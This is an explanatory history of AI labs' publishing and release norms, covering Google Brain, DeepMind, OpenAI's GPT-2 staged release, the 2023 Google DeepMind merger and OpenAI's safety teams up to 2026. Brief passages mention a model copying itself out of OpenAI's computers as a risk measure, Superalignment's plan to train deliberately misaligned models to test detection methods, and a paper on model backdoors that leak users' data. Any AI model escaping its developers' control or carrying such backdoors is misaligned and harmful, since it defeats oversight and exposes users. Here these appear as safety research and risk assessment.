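After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google staff asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, replied that wrong answers carried more "reputational risk" for Google than for a start-up, so it had to move more conservatively. His explanation is as much about the risk to Google's reputation as about harm to users. Concern for reputation can make a company as cautious as concern for safety does, but that caution will weaken once the company fears that waiting will hurt its reputation more than releasing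 a flawed product.

### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

Brain's open publishing had always depended on the company's permission, and a dispute in late 2020 showed how little people agreed on what that permission covered. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team, which was part of Dean's organization. She wrote a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and other colleagues. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that ever larger language models use a lot of energy, absorb biases from text that nobody can properly check, and write fluently enough to mislead readers about how much the models understand.

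In November a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and set conditions for staying. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru maintains that she was fired.

In an email to staff, Dean presented Google's actions as an ordinary quality check. He said that papers needed two weeks of internal review, but the authors had shared this one only a day before the conference deadline and submitted it before the review finished. According to Dean, reviewers then found that it ignored relevant work, including research on making models more efficient and reducing bias.

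Colleagues disputed that the check was ordinary. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of their literature review. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest letter. Later that December, drawing on internal documents and interviews, Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin reported for Reuters that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics" during 2020. Authors had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as facial analysis, and in at least three cases managers had asked authors not to cast Google's technology in a negative light.

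A late submission and a weak literature review could both be real faults, but they would normally lead to a revision, and there was still time for one before the paper's publication in March 2021. This case was different because managers responsible for Google's language models were also judging a critique of language models. A critic of the whole approach had reason to doubt that the approvers were neutral, unlike an engineer who submitted a new translation method through the same system. Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, in February 2021, saying that she had broken its rules on moving confidential files.

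### OpenAI's promise of openness

OpenAI's founders presented the lab as an alternative to research inside large companies. OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage researchers to publish their papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Its backers committed $1 billion, and it argued that freedom from financial obligations would let it focus on benefiting people.

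OpenAI attached conditions to the promise quite early. When it had 60 researchers and engineers, it said on its mission page that it would not keep information private for private benefit, but that in the long term it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when safety required it. In its April 2018 charter, it said more definitely that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

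OpenAI said in its tax filings for 2016 and 2017 that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities", but it dropped this wording from the one for 2018, according to Gioino (2026) in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could pay investors a limited profit, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. A lab with such investors has commercial as well as safety reasons for secrecy, and outsiders can't easily tell which led to a given decision.

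### GPT-2 as a publication experiment

OpenAI first acted on the charter's forecast in February 2019, with its language model GPT-2. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. About half the text samples it generated on familiar subjects were reasonable.

*Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would withhold the full GPT-2 model, its dataset and its training code. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce spam and abuse in bulk. It released a much smaller version and a technical paper. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the full model, but hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.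 OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

In May OpenAI turned the decision into a "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects in between. The table uses OpenAI's later, corrected parameter counts.

| 2019 | Version released (million parameters) | What OpenAI said about the decision |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 | Larger versions could produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale |
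| May | 355 | Many others could already train a similar model, and the risk of misuse was substantially lower than for the full one |
| August | 774 | Four research partners were studying this version and the full one |
| November | 1,558 | People found it only slightly more credible than the last version, and there was no strong evidence of misuse |

The partners gave OpenAI evidence it would otherwise have lacked. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72 percent of one group judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. However, a person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

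OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but considered it too inaccurate to use alone. For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 posts on a website are machine-written, and the detector classifies 95 percent of both human and machine posts correctly. It would correctly flag 95 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 495 human ones, so more than four in five flagged posts would be human-written. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need at least 99.9 percent accuracy.

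On Cornell's ten-point credibility scale, the three largest versions of GPT-2 scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. This is a sensible way to judge a single step, but it compares each release only with the previous one. A lab that always reasons this way could, after many small steps, release a model that it would have refused to release in one go.

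Some other developers followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, held back a large version of a conversational system, and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI did the same with Grover, a model that wrote news articles. But by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Later that month two recent computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-sized replica. OpenAI still completed its staged release, to give the field a test case of the whole process.

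Some researchers accused OpenAI of exploiting public fear of AI with its staged release of GPT-2, and others thought it had broken a useful norm of openness for little gain. OpenAI itself concluded that staged release and research partnerships were both worth repeating, MIT Technology Review reported. The lack of known misuse doesn't show who was right. It might mean that the delay worked, that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, or that nobody noticed the misuse, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The partners' research is better evidence for the method, because most of it needed early access to the larger versions.

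*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* later proposed improving staged release by having a neutral board choose who receives early access, partly so that auditors needn't fear losing it after an unflattering report. Staged release also works only while the developer controls the next stage, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes a case where the developer lost that control. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers before publishing the model's weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

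From June 2020, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, its next large model, through a service on its own servers and did not publish the weights. It said that the income would pay for research, that few customers could run so large a model themselves, and that it could cut off anyone who misused the service. This made the release partly reversible. It also tied OpenAI's main safety measure to a product, so the staff who watched for misuse and the staff who looked for customers now worked on the same service.

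### Three groups at OpenAI, and a departure

OpenAI's staff disagreed about the lab's direction. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had called the lab's factions "tribes" in a 2019 email to employees. In *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao identifies three groups, for exploratory research, safety and the start-up. Broadly, the first wanted to extend what AI could do, the second worried most about its dangers, and the third wanted to build quickly and find users. The groups reflected people's loyalties more than their departments. Dario Amodei, for example, led research and helped to build GPT-2 and GPT-3, and was also among those most concerned about safety.

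In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Amodei was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues. It said the group was planning a new project that would probably focus less on product development and more on research, and that OpenAI supported the move. The same announcement put Mira Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships, which brought those teams closer together as some of OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers were leaving.

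The founders of Anthropic, which announced its plans in May 2021, say their disagreement went beyond products. Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that after GPT-2 and GPT-3 the group shared a belief that models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without end, but that scale alone would not give them good values, so developers also needed to work on alignment. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that the group had left over the Microsoft deal or over commercialisation as such, and pointed out that he had helped commercialise GPT-3. He said the issue was how to do it, and whether the people in charge could be trusted to do it carefully. He thought it more productive to pursue his own vision elsewhere than to keep arguing with someone else's.

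The two accounts are compatible, but each side left out what would embarrass it. OpenAI did not mention trust, and Amodei gave his fullest explanations years later, when Anthropic was competing with OpenAI for customers and staff. Three of the seven people credited with the original GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, were among Anthropic's founders, which supports the idea that the split concerned the lab's direction more than individual careers. These founders had tried out a more cautious publication norm at OpenAI and could now write one for a whole company.

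Anthropic went further than OpenAI had with GPT-2. In *Core views on AI safety*, it said that it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Waiting had a commercial cost, since ChatGPT came out in the meantime. Anthropic began to deploy Claude once rivals' best public models had narrowed the gap, not because Claude had passed a safety standard. Its caution therefore depended partly on how fast its competitors moved, as OpenAI's had in 2019 when it considered how soon others would replicate GPT-2.

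### The norms side by side

By 2022 all four labs accepted that some work should stay private and that the release of some models should be delayed. They differed over who made those decisions and what ended a delay. The table records stated policies and reported decisions, which individual researchers did not always agree with.

| Lab | Publication norm | Release norm | Risk norm |
|---|---|---|---|
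| Brain | Dean's 2020 email required two weeks of company review before researchers submitted a paper | Kruppa and Schechner reported that executives refused to release a chatbot that fell short of safety and fairness standards | CNBC reported Dean's view that errors would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's |
| DeepMind | Jumper and colleagues published AlphaFold in a journal, with its code, after years of work | DeepMind described Sparrow as a research model and kept it from the public | Legassick and Harding wanted all applications to remain under meaningful human control |
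| OpenAI | OpenAI expected safety concerns to reduce its publishing, but not its sharing of safety research | OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and studied each one | OpenAI weighed likely misuse against benefits and how soon others would build the same model |
| Early Anthropic | In *Core views*, Anthropic said that it generally did not publish capability research | In *Core views*, Anthropic said that it held Claude back until public models had nearly caught up | In *Core views*, Anthropic planned for the possibility that alignment would prove very hard |

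## Google joins Brain and DeepMind, 2023–2026

On 20 April 2023, Google announced that it would merge Brain and DeepMind into one unit, Google DeepMind, with one chief executive and one main project. Over the next three years, Google moved more of its AI work into the new unit and tightened its rules on publishing papers. Google briefly had the best model in the world, fell behind again, and changed the unit's leadership in August 2026.

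### Why Google merged the labs, and who took charge

The main reason Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave staff for the merger was speed. He and Hassabis wrote in *Google DeepMind* that one focused team backed by the company's computing power would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Pichai added that the unit would help Google build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly", but did not explain how a merger would make them safer.

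Competition clearly prompted the merger, though neither Pichai's note nor Demis Hassabis's named a competitor. Google had declared a "code red" after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 because it feared for its search business, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Alba and Love described the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind. Almost three years later, Hassabis explained it more plainly in an interview, saying that even Google "didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects. Lichtenberg (2026) covered the interview in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*.

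Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit. Jeff Dean became Google's chief scientist and reported to Pichai. Pichai called this an elevated role, but two people familiar with the change told Alba and Love that Dean was leaving management and would no longer oversee large teams. Zoubin Ghahramani, who had led Brain, now reported to Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's head of research. Kavukcuoglu would also lead a new Scientific Board, with members from across the merged groups, to oversee research direction. Eli Collins joined Hassabis's leadership team as vice-president of product, according to the note Google DeepMind published.

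Brain's leaders therefore answered to DeepMind's, which is closer to absorption than to a merger of equals. But DeepMind also lost its distance from Google's products, since its main task was now to build the model they would run on. Both groups had some reason to feel that they were the acquired company, in Nahavandi and Malekzadeh's terms.

The merger was also incomplete, because the rest of Google Research stayed separate under James Manyika and some of its teams kept building models. A year later, in *Building for our AI future*, Pichai announced that he was moving all of that model building into Google DeepMind, along with some of the staff who worked on responsible AI. Google's product groups then had one place to go for models.

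Google took 18 months after the merger to put the people who trained its main model and the people who ran its Gemini chatbot under the same manager. The chatbot's team stayed in the search and advertising division until October 2024. The Information called this a mistake in the original merger, because Hassabis was in charge of the models but not of how Google rolled out products based on them. In *The AI opportunity*, Pichai (2024) expected the move to improve feedback between the two groups, speed up the deployment of new models and make post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes how a model answers people) more efficient.

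### One model instead of several

Dean says the idea for Gemini began with a one-page memo. In *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, a Latent Space podcast interview, he recalled telling colleagues that Google was "being stupid by fragmenting our resources". Brain had a large language model project, and others in Brain and Google Research were working on multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text. DeepMind had its own language model, Chinchilla, and a multimodal one, Flamingo. Dean proposed that the groups combine their chips and best people to build a single model that would be multimodal from the start.

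The way Brain shared out computing power had made such a project difficult. A former OpenAI vice-president who had later worked at Google thought that OpenAI had been willing to bet everything on one thing, while at Google everyone had a quota. When the podcast's hosts put this view to Dean, he said he would "somewhat agree". A quota system suits a lab whose researchers each have a different idea to try, but it works badly when the best-supported idea in the field is to make one model much larger, because nobody's quota is big enough.

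Suppose a company has enough chips to train a frontier model in three months. If it splits the chips equally between two labs, each will need six months to train the same model, or can stop after three with half as much training. A rival that puts the same number of chips into one project will beat both.

*Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind* (Smith, 2023) reports that SemiAnalysis, which covers the chip industry, estimated in 2023 that Google's computing infrastructure would be five times as powerful as OpenAI's by the end of that year. Half of that would still have been more than OpenAI had. Hassabis's explanation can therefore be right only if much of Google's capacity was being used for other things, such as search, YouTube and cloud customers, which is likely. In that case, the shortage resulted partly from how Google's leaders chose to allocate computing power, and the merger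 made that choice easier by giving them one project to favour.

A second project also provides some insurance, because two labs that choose their own goals are less likely to overlook the same thing. A mistake in the plan for a single model affects everything the company builds from it. Dean and Hassabis don't seem to have discussed this risk in public, but it became important in 2025.

Brain and DeepMind were already working together when Google announced their merger in April 2023. The Decoder's *With Google Deepmind Pichai is putting all his chips on one card* noted at the time that The Information had reported on their secret joint project, Gemini, a month earlier. Dean chose the name, which is Latin for "twins", because he saw the two organisations as like twins coming together. He also liked the association with NASA's Gemini programme, which prepared the way for Apollo.

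Google chose Dean, from Brain, and Oriol Vinyals, from DeepMind, to lead the project's technical work together, so each group had a leader it knew.

### Combining staff in London and Mountain View

Brain's largest office was in Mountain View, California, and DeepMind's was in London. London is eight hours ahead, so if people in both places work from nine to six, they share one hour a day. An engineer in London who needs a decision from California at lunchtime has to wait until 5 p.m. or call someone before dawn there.

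By the summer of 2023, hundreds of people were working on Gemini, and they had to settle differences over "everything from remote work to code", according to Victor in *How Google is Planning to Beat OpenAI*. Differences in code cause practical problems when labs merge because researchers run their experiments on in-house software. Someone who moves to another group's system has to relearn how to start a training run, find the data and work out why a run failed. Weber and Camerer's students had a similar but smaller problem when they had to learn a stranger's names for pictures.

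The two labs did already share some technology. DeepMind had adopted JAX, a Google tool for writing and training neural networks, in 2020, and the first Gemini models used both JAX and Pathways, Google's system for coordinating very large numbers of chips. Google also merged the teams that maintained its machine-learning infrastructure. Pichai said in April 2024 that this had sped up decisions and led to "smarter compute allocation", but he gave no figures.

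Researchers outside the main project probably saw the new allocation differently. *Gemini Above All*, ITdaily's 2025 summary of a Financial Times investigation, reported that teams working on commercial Gemini products had more access to resources than research teams. Some imbalance of this kind follows from the decision to merge, because chips that Google pooled for one large model were no longer available for twenty small experiments. Dean defended the merger in July 2024, telling Goldman (2024) in *Google chief scientist Jeff Dean* that combining the teams had given Google "a better set of ideas to build on" and allowed it to train one large model instead of supporting several fragmented efforts.

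Credit was harder to pool. In the 2010s, a DeepMind scientist could hope to be a named author of a paper that others would cite for years. John Jumper was first author of the AlphaFold paper and shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for the work in 2024. The technical report on the first Gemini models named hundreds of contributors, grouped them by role and listed those in each role in random order. That is fair to a team of that size, but a future employer can learn little from it about what any one person did. Paruchuri, Nerkar and Hambrick had linked this kind of lost standing to lower productivity among pharmaceutical inventors.

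Some of DeepMind's researchers also found that their work mattered less than before. Sid Jayakumar, who had spent seven years there, told Smith that DeepMind had asked senior researchers to recreate a university inside a company. After the merger, people who had come for that felt that "what we were hired to do is no longer the priority". One former scientist left partly because he doubted that his fundamental research would survive the push for commercial results.

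Smith counted 16 former DeepMind employees who founded companies in the 12 months to November 2023, compared with seven in the year before. The increase is weak evidence about the merger, because almost half of the 12 months came before it and investors were offering AI researchers large sums to leave every lab. The people who left also disagreed about what was wrong. Some wanted more freedom to do basic research, while others thought Google was still too slow and too nervous about releasing anything imperfect. Arthur Mensch, who left to co-found the French AI company Mistral, complained that DeepMind was "not innovative enough".

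Jayakumar supported the change. He said Google had "never moved faster" and that he would have worried more if it had stuck to open-ended research.

By June 2024 the complaints were more about control. PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products* summarised Bloomberg Businessweek's interviews with about two dozen Google employees. Some researchers resented guidelines they felt management had forced on them, and two people described growing fatigue. Hassabis called it "an interesting learning curve for all of us", saying that he was learning about launching products while the product teams were learning to handle a technology that could behave strangely in public.

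### Papers wait for products

Google began to change its publication practice before the merger. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Dean had told Google's research division at a February meeting that it would share papers only after the company had turned the findings into products. The Post cited people who knew about the meeting. According to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which summarized the Post's story, Google had come to worry that its papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT. Fox Business asked Google for comment but printed no reply.

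A researcher who found a cheaper way to train a model could plan around a conference deadline under the two-week review that Dean described in 2020. Under the reported 2023 rule, the researcher had to wait until Google had used the method, so the delay depended on a product team's schedule. Accounts of the rule don't explain what happened to a finding that no product team wanted.

DeepMind's scientists described a similar system two years later. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former research scientists, that the lab had made its vetting stricter and added bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) also reports that researchers needed several approvals and that strategically important papers faced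 a six-month embargo. Some papers never came out. One former scientist thought the company now cared more about the product and "less about research for the public good".

Google released Gemini 2.0 in December 2024 and Gemini 2.5 the following March, so the six-month embargo could have kept a paper on a method that was new in the first model secret until after the second came out. The embargo is meant to do this, but it also gives another lab six months to find and publish the same method. One scientist told the Financial Times that a ban on publishing was a "career killer", ITdaily reported.

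DeepMind did not deny that its policy had changed. It told the Financial Times that it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests, and that it still shared a great deal of work with other scientists. It is therefore fairly certain that the rules became stricter, but outsiders can't tell how many papers the rules delayed or stopped because they can't count unpublished papers.

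The scientists said that Google sometimes held back a paper because a competitor could use the method. Withholding such papers slows other labs, including dangerous or careless ones, and Anthropic gave a related reason for keeping its own capability research private. But three former DeepMind scientists said that the company was also reluctant to publish results that showed Gemini's weaknesses compared with its rivals. Users, customers and regulators need those results, but the managers who approve their publication have an interest in making Gemini look good. Google had the same conflict of interest in 2020, when it blocked Timnit Gebru's paper on large language models.

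ITdaily reported that DeepMind had blocked papers about security vulnerabilities in other companies' AI systems because it did not want to appear hostile. A person close to DeepMind disputed this in the Financial Times, saying the lab routinely published such work after giving the affected company a chance to fix the flaw.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing work as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. In May 2024, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, had already published AlphaFold 3 in Nature without its code, unlike the earlier version. Scientists protested in an open letter, and the companies released the code that November, with restrictions on commercial use. The delay had more to do with the drug-discovery business than with protecting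 Gemini.

Google DeepMind kept publishing research. Its *Publications* page listed a selection of 269 works, the latest dated 29 November 2026. A September 2026 paper described hidden "backdoors" that let an attacker steal data from a model's other users. The page can't settle the dispute because it doesn't show any work the lab withheld.

The merger did not cause all of this. Dean announced the first rule two months before it, in a division that did not include DeepMind, and ChatGPT would have given both labs a reason for secrecy even without the merger. But before 2023, DeepMind's papers on language models revealed little about anything it was trying to sell, and the merger put its researchers on the team whose product the secrecy was meant to protect.

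### Testing the claim of speed

Pichai wrote in April 2024 that the merger had "helped accelerate our Gemini models". Hassabis made the same case in February 2026, telling Fortune that Google had recovered the "shipping culture" of 10 to 15 years earlier, when it took calculated risks and released things quickly. Two months later he described a return to working like a start-up, with people from around the company "pushing in one direction", according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026).

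The dates allow a rough check. The table leaves out the smaller and cheaper versions of each model.

| Date | Months since the merger | Event |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 0 | Google merges Brain and DeepMind |
| December 2023 | 8 | Google releases Gemini 1.0 |
| February 2024 | 10 | Google announces Gemini 1.5 Pro, which can take in about a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once |
| December 2024 | 20 | Google introduces Gemini 2.0 |
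| March 2025 | 23 | Google introduces Gemini 2.5 |
| November 2025 | 31 | Google releases Gemini 3 and briefly overtakes its rivals |
| May 2026 | 37 | Google unveils Gemini 3.5 Pro and promises it for June |
| June to August 2026 | 38–40 | Google misses the June date and another in mid-July; Nolan counts three missed dates in all |
| October 2026 | 42 | Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first |

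Gemini took longer to develop than the eight months between the merger and its release, because the two labs had been working on it together since at least March 2023. The gaps between the main models up to Gemini 3 were two, ten, three and eight months, so they did not shorten steadily. The gaps are also a poor measure of speed, since Google decides which improvements deserve a new version number.

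Between December 2021 and April 2022, before the merger, Brain and DeepMind described at least four large models: DeepMind's Gopher, Chinchilla and Flamingo, and Google's PaLM. But they rarely let the public use their models. The clearest change in the record after the merger is that Google routinely put its best models into products.

Even that change may not have come from the merger. Google opened its first public chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, a month before the labs merged. Panic over ChatGPT had already overcome the caution that led Google to withhold LaMDA from the public.

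Several other things changed at about the same time. Google acquired far more computing power, and its co-founder Sergey Brin came back to work on AI. *A Story of Fall and Rise*, a popular history of the period by Cronica IA, dates Google's recovery to both the merger and Brin's return. Lichtenberg reports that in a February 2025 memo, Brin recommended coming to the office at least every weekday and called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" of productivity. Going from 40 hours to 60 would give a team 50% more working time, whoever manages it. Google also rehired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, in 2024 and made him a leader of Gemini.

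A model's rank also depends on its rivals, so Google could have kept improving at the same pace and still fallen from first place to sixth or lower. Google led in November 2025, but OpenAI responded with its own "code red", and by the following spring Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead. In August 2026 Micah Hill-Smith, the head of Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's strongest available model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs.

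Three engineers at Google DeepMind blamed the delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro on the company's failure to prioritize coding. One said the mistake dated from the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Meanwhile, its rivals were building models that could write software and carry out long tasks alone, abilities that later became the basis of products for people who don't write code. The engineer said that by the time a company notices such a gap, months have passed, and "then it also becomes political". Google acknowledged that it needed to improve in both areas and said its teams were working on it.

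The lack of a second project may have contributed to Google's neglect of coding. If Brain and DeepMind had still been choosing their own goals, one might have bet on coding while the other worked on chat. Nobody can know whether that would have happened, and OpenAI and Anthropic managed to focus on coding without a second lab. Still, shared management speeds up work on whatever the managers choose, even when they choose wrongly, as Google did with coding.

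The missed dates are also ambiguous. Calcalist, carrying a Reuters report, wrote that Google had delayed the flagship model by two months after internal tests of its performance. A lab can miss a date because it held back a disappointing model rather than because it works slowly, and a June release would have improved the table but nothing else.

The same combined lab took the lead in 2025 and lost it in 2026, so its structure alone can't explain either result. To isolate the merger's effect, a researcher would need to know how Gemini would have done if it had remained a joint project between two separate labs. Internal records might help if they showed how long it took to approve a training run before and after April 2023, or how many runs duplicated each other, but Google has published neither figure. Pooling chips probably brought some gain in speed, but the public evidence doesn't show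 how large the gain was or whether Google needed a full merger to get it.

### Hassabis gives up daily control

In April 2026, after Anthropic previewed a powerful model called Claude Mythos, Brin urged hundreds of staff at a meeting to move faster. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) cites two sources who said he had also been telling key people to commit fully to Gemini.

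On 5 August Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, while continuing to run Isomorphic Labs. Kavukcuoglu took over the daily running of the lab as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai. He is responsible for Gemini, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve developers. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis said the move would let Hassabis concentrate on the future of artificial general intelligence and on science. Hassabis wrote that the Gemini models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while".

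Dean left on the same day to start a company, Discovery Loop, with Alphabet as a founding investor. Vinyals went with him, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. The two had been Gemini's original technical leaders. Shazeer, whom Google had rehired to help lead the project, had already moved to OpenAI in June.

Three engineers told Nolan the change moved power from London to Mountain View, where Kavukcuoglu works. They also thought a lab without its own chief executive was becoming an ordinary part of Google. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend" and said many colleagues were upset at losing some of their separation from Alphabet. Another said the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time.

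Google disputed this. A spokesperson said that power was not shifting to Mountain View, that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that the lab would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy.

The two sides were partly talking about different things, since Google can keep a large London office full of senior people while making the final decisions about Gemini in California. The published evidence supports the engineers on who decides, because the person with daily control now works in Mountain View and there is no longer a DeepMind chief executive between that person and Pichai. Whether research has become less free is harder to tell, because Google does not publish which projects get chips or which papers get approval.

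Burnout came up as often as autonomy. One engineer had been working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time" and said that constant crunch time usually doesn't work well. Google replied that competition in AI was fierce, and cited researchers who had spoken enthusiastically in public about their jobs. Nolan spoke to three current employees and one former employee of a lab that employs thousands, and unhappy people have more reason to talk to a reporter. But the complaints match the fatigue Bloomberg Businessweek had found two years earlier, when Google's competitive position was quite different.

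The departures had other causes too. In one week of June 2026, Google lost Shazeer to OpenAI and Jumper to Anthropic, and two more of AlphaFold's developers followed Jumper. Employees mentioned frustration at being behind, but also aggressive offers from rivals and the hope of getting rich from shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Google might have lost some of these people even if morale had been perfect.

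The terms of DeepMind's 2014 sale to Google had reportedly ruled out military uses of its technology, but in April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, a member of DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June after months of argument inside the company, during which he had tried to win Dean's support. A group of London staff began campaigning for a union. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily but said it would negotiate in good faith.

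Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first in October, less than three months after Kavukcuoglu took over. The new leadership can't take much of the credit, because Google had said before the change that it was already training Gemini 4.

Hassabis's move may matter more for safety than for speed. He had defended staying close to Google as a way to be heard on safety. As chair, he still advises Kavukcuoglu and Pichai and has more time to think about the risks of advanced AI. But he no longer runs the lab that decides what to train and when a model is ready, so his objections are easier to overrule.

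## OpenAI's separate safety teams, 2023 to February 2026

In July 2023, three months after Google merged its two AI labs, OpenAI moved part of its safety work into a separate team called Superalignment. The team worked on the dangers of AI much smarter than people, and OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to the problem. By the end of that year, OpenAI had three safety teams with different tasks. In 2024 it also had two smaller groups, AGI Readiness, which worked on policy, and Mission Alignment, which dealt with the company's purpose. By February 2026, OpenAI had closed Superalignment and both smaller groups.

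### Three teams in December 2023

OpenAI announced a team called Preparedness in October 2023. The team's founder, the MIT professor Aleksander Madry (2023), described OpenAI's safety work as a spectrum in a talk that December, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*. At one end, a team called Safety Systems tried to stop people from exploiting OpenAI's products to do harm. At the other end, the Superalignment team worried about "bad AIs doing bad things to people". Preparedness would handle what was left, which Madry described as bad people doing bad things with AI.

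That makes Preparedness sound much like Safety Systems. OpenAI's own description, which The Decoder covered, is clearer because it divides the teams by the kind of model they studied.

| Team | Models it studied | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Systems | Models already in use, such as those behind ChatGPT | Preventing misuse |
| Preparedness | Frontier models, including those in development | Measuring and forecasting catastrophic risks |
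| Superalignment | Future models much smarter than people | Finding ways to supervise and control them |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out the new team's duties. Staff would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks, help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, persuade people, or act autonomously. They would grade each risk from low to critical. OpenAI would release a model only if every grade was medium or lower after safeguards, and would stop developing a model if any grade was still critical. For example, a model that gave someone who had taken an introductory biology course meaningful help in making a biological weapon would be graded high. OpenAI could keep training it but could not release it until safeguards lowered the grade.

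The teams' work still overlapped. One sign of critical autonomy was a model's ability to copy itself out of OpenAI's computers, so Preparedness would be measuring a danger that Superalignment was trying to prevent.

Preparedness would report to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members came from research and product as well as the safety teams. A listener at Madry's talk objected that a group made up only of OpenAI employees would have a selection bias. Madry replied that the group was meant to guide internal decisions, that OpenAI also took outside advice, and that he too disliked groupthink.

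### What Superalignment was for

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) began with the problem that reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on people to judge a system's work, which they won't be able to do when the system is much smarter than they are. OpenAI had no other way to control such systems, and thought they might arrive within the decade.

The team aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up the work. The team would first need a way to train such a system on tasks that people find hard to evaluate, probably with other AI systems helping to check the answers. It would then search the system's behaviour and internal workings for problems. Finally, it would train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to see whether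 its methods caught them.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team together. Leike said in a post quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) that most of the existing alignment team had joined them. He also wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

OpenAI's pledge was for "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The amount depended on what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would not grow as the company bought more chips. OpenAI gave no schedule, and a person familiar with the team later said that staff never learned whether to expect 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of it in the last year.

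The three readings differ widely. If OpenAI's chips could do 100 units of work a year in July 2023 and its capacity then grew tenfold in three years, the first reading would give alignment research 20 units a year, which would fall from 20 percent of the company's capacity to 2 percent. The second would give it 5 units a year, which would fall to 0.5 percent of capacity. Under the third, OpenAI could refuse nearly every request until 2026 and still keep its promise.

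In the announcement, OpenAI dedicated the computing power to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. It said the new team's work was in addition to existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. The pledge was therefore not strictly limited to one team, though it didn't cover every kind of safety work.

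### Weak-to-strong generalisation

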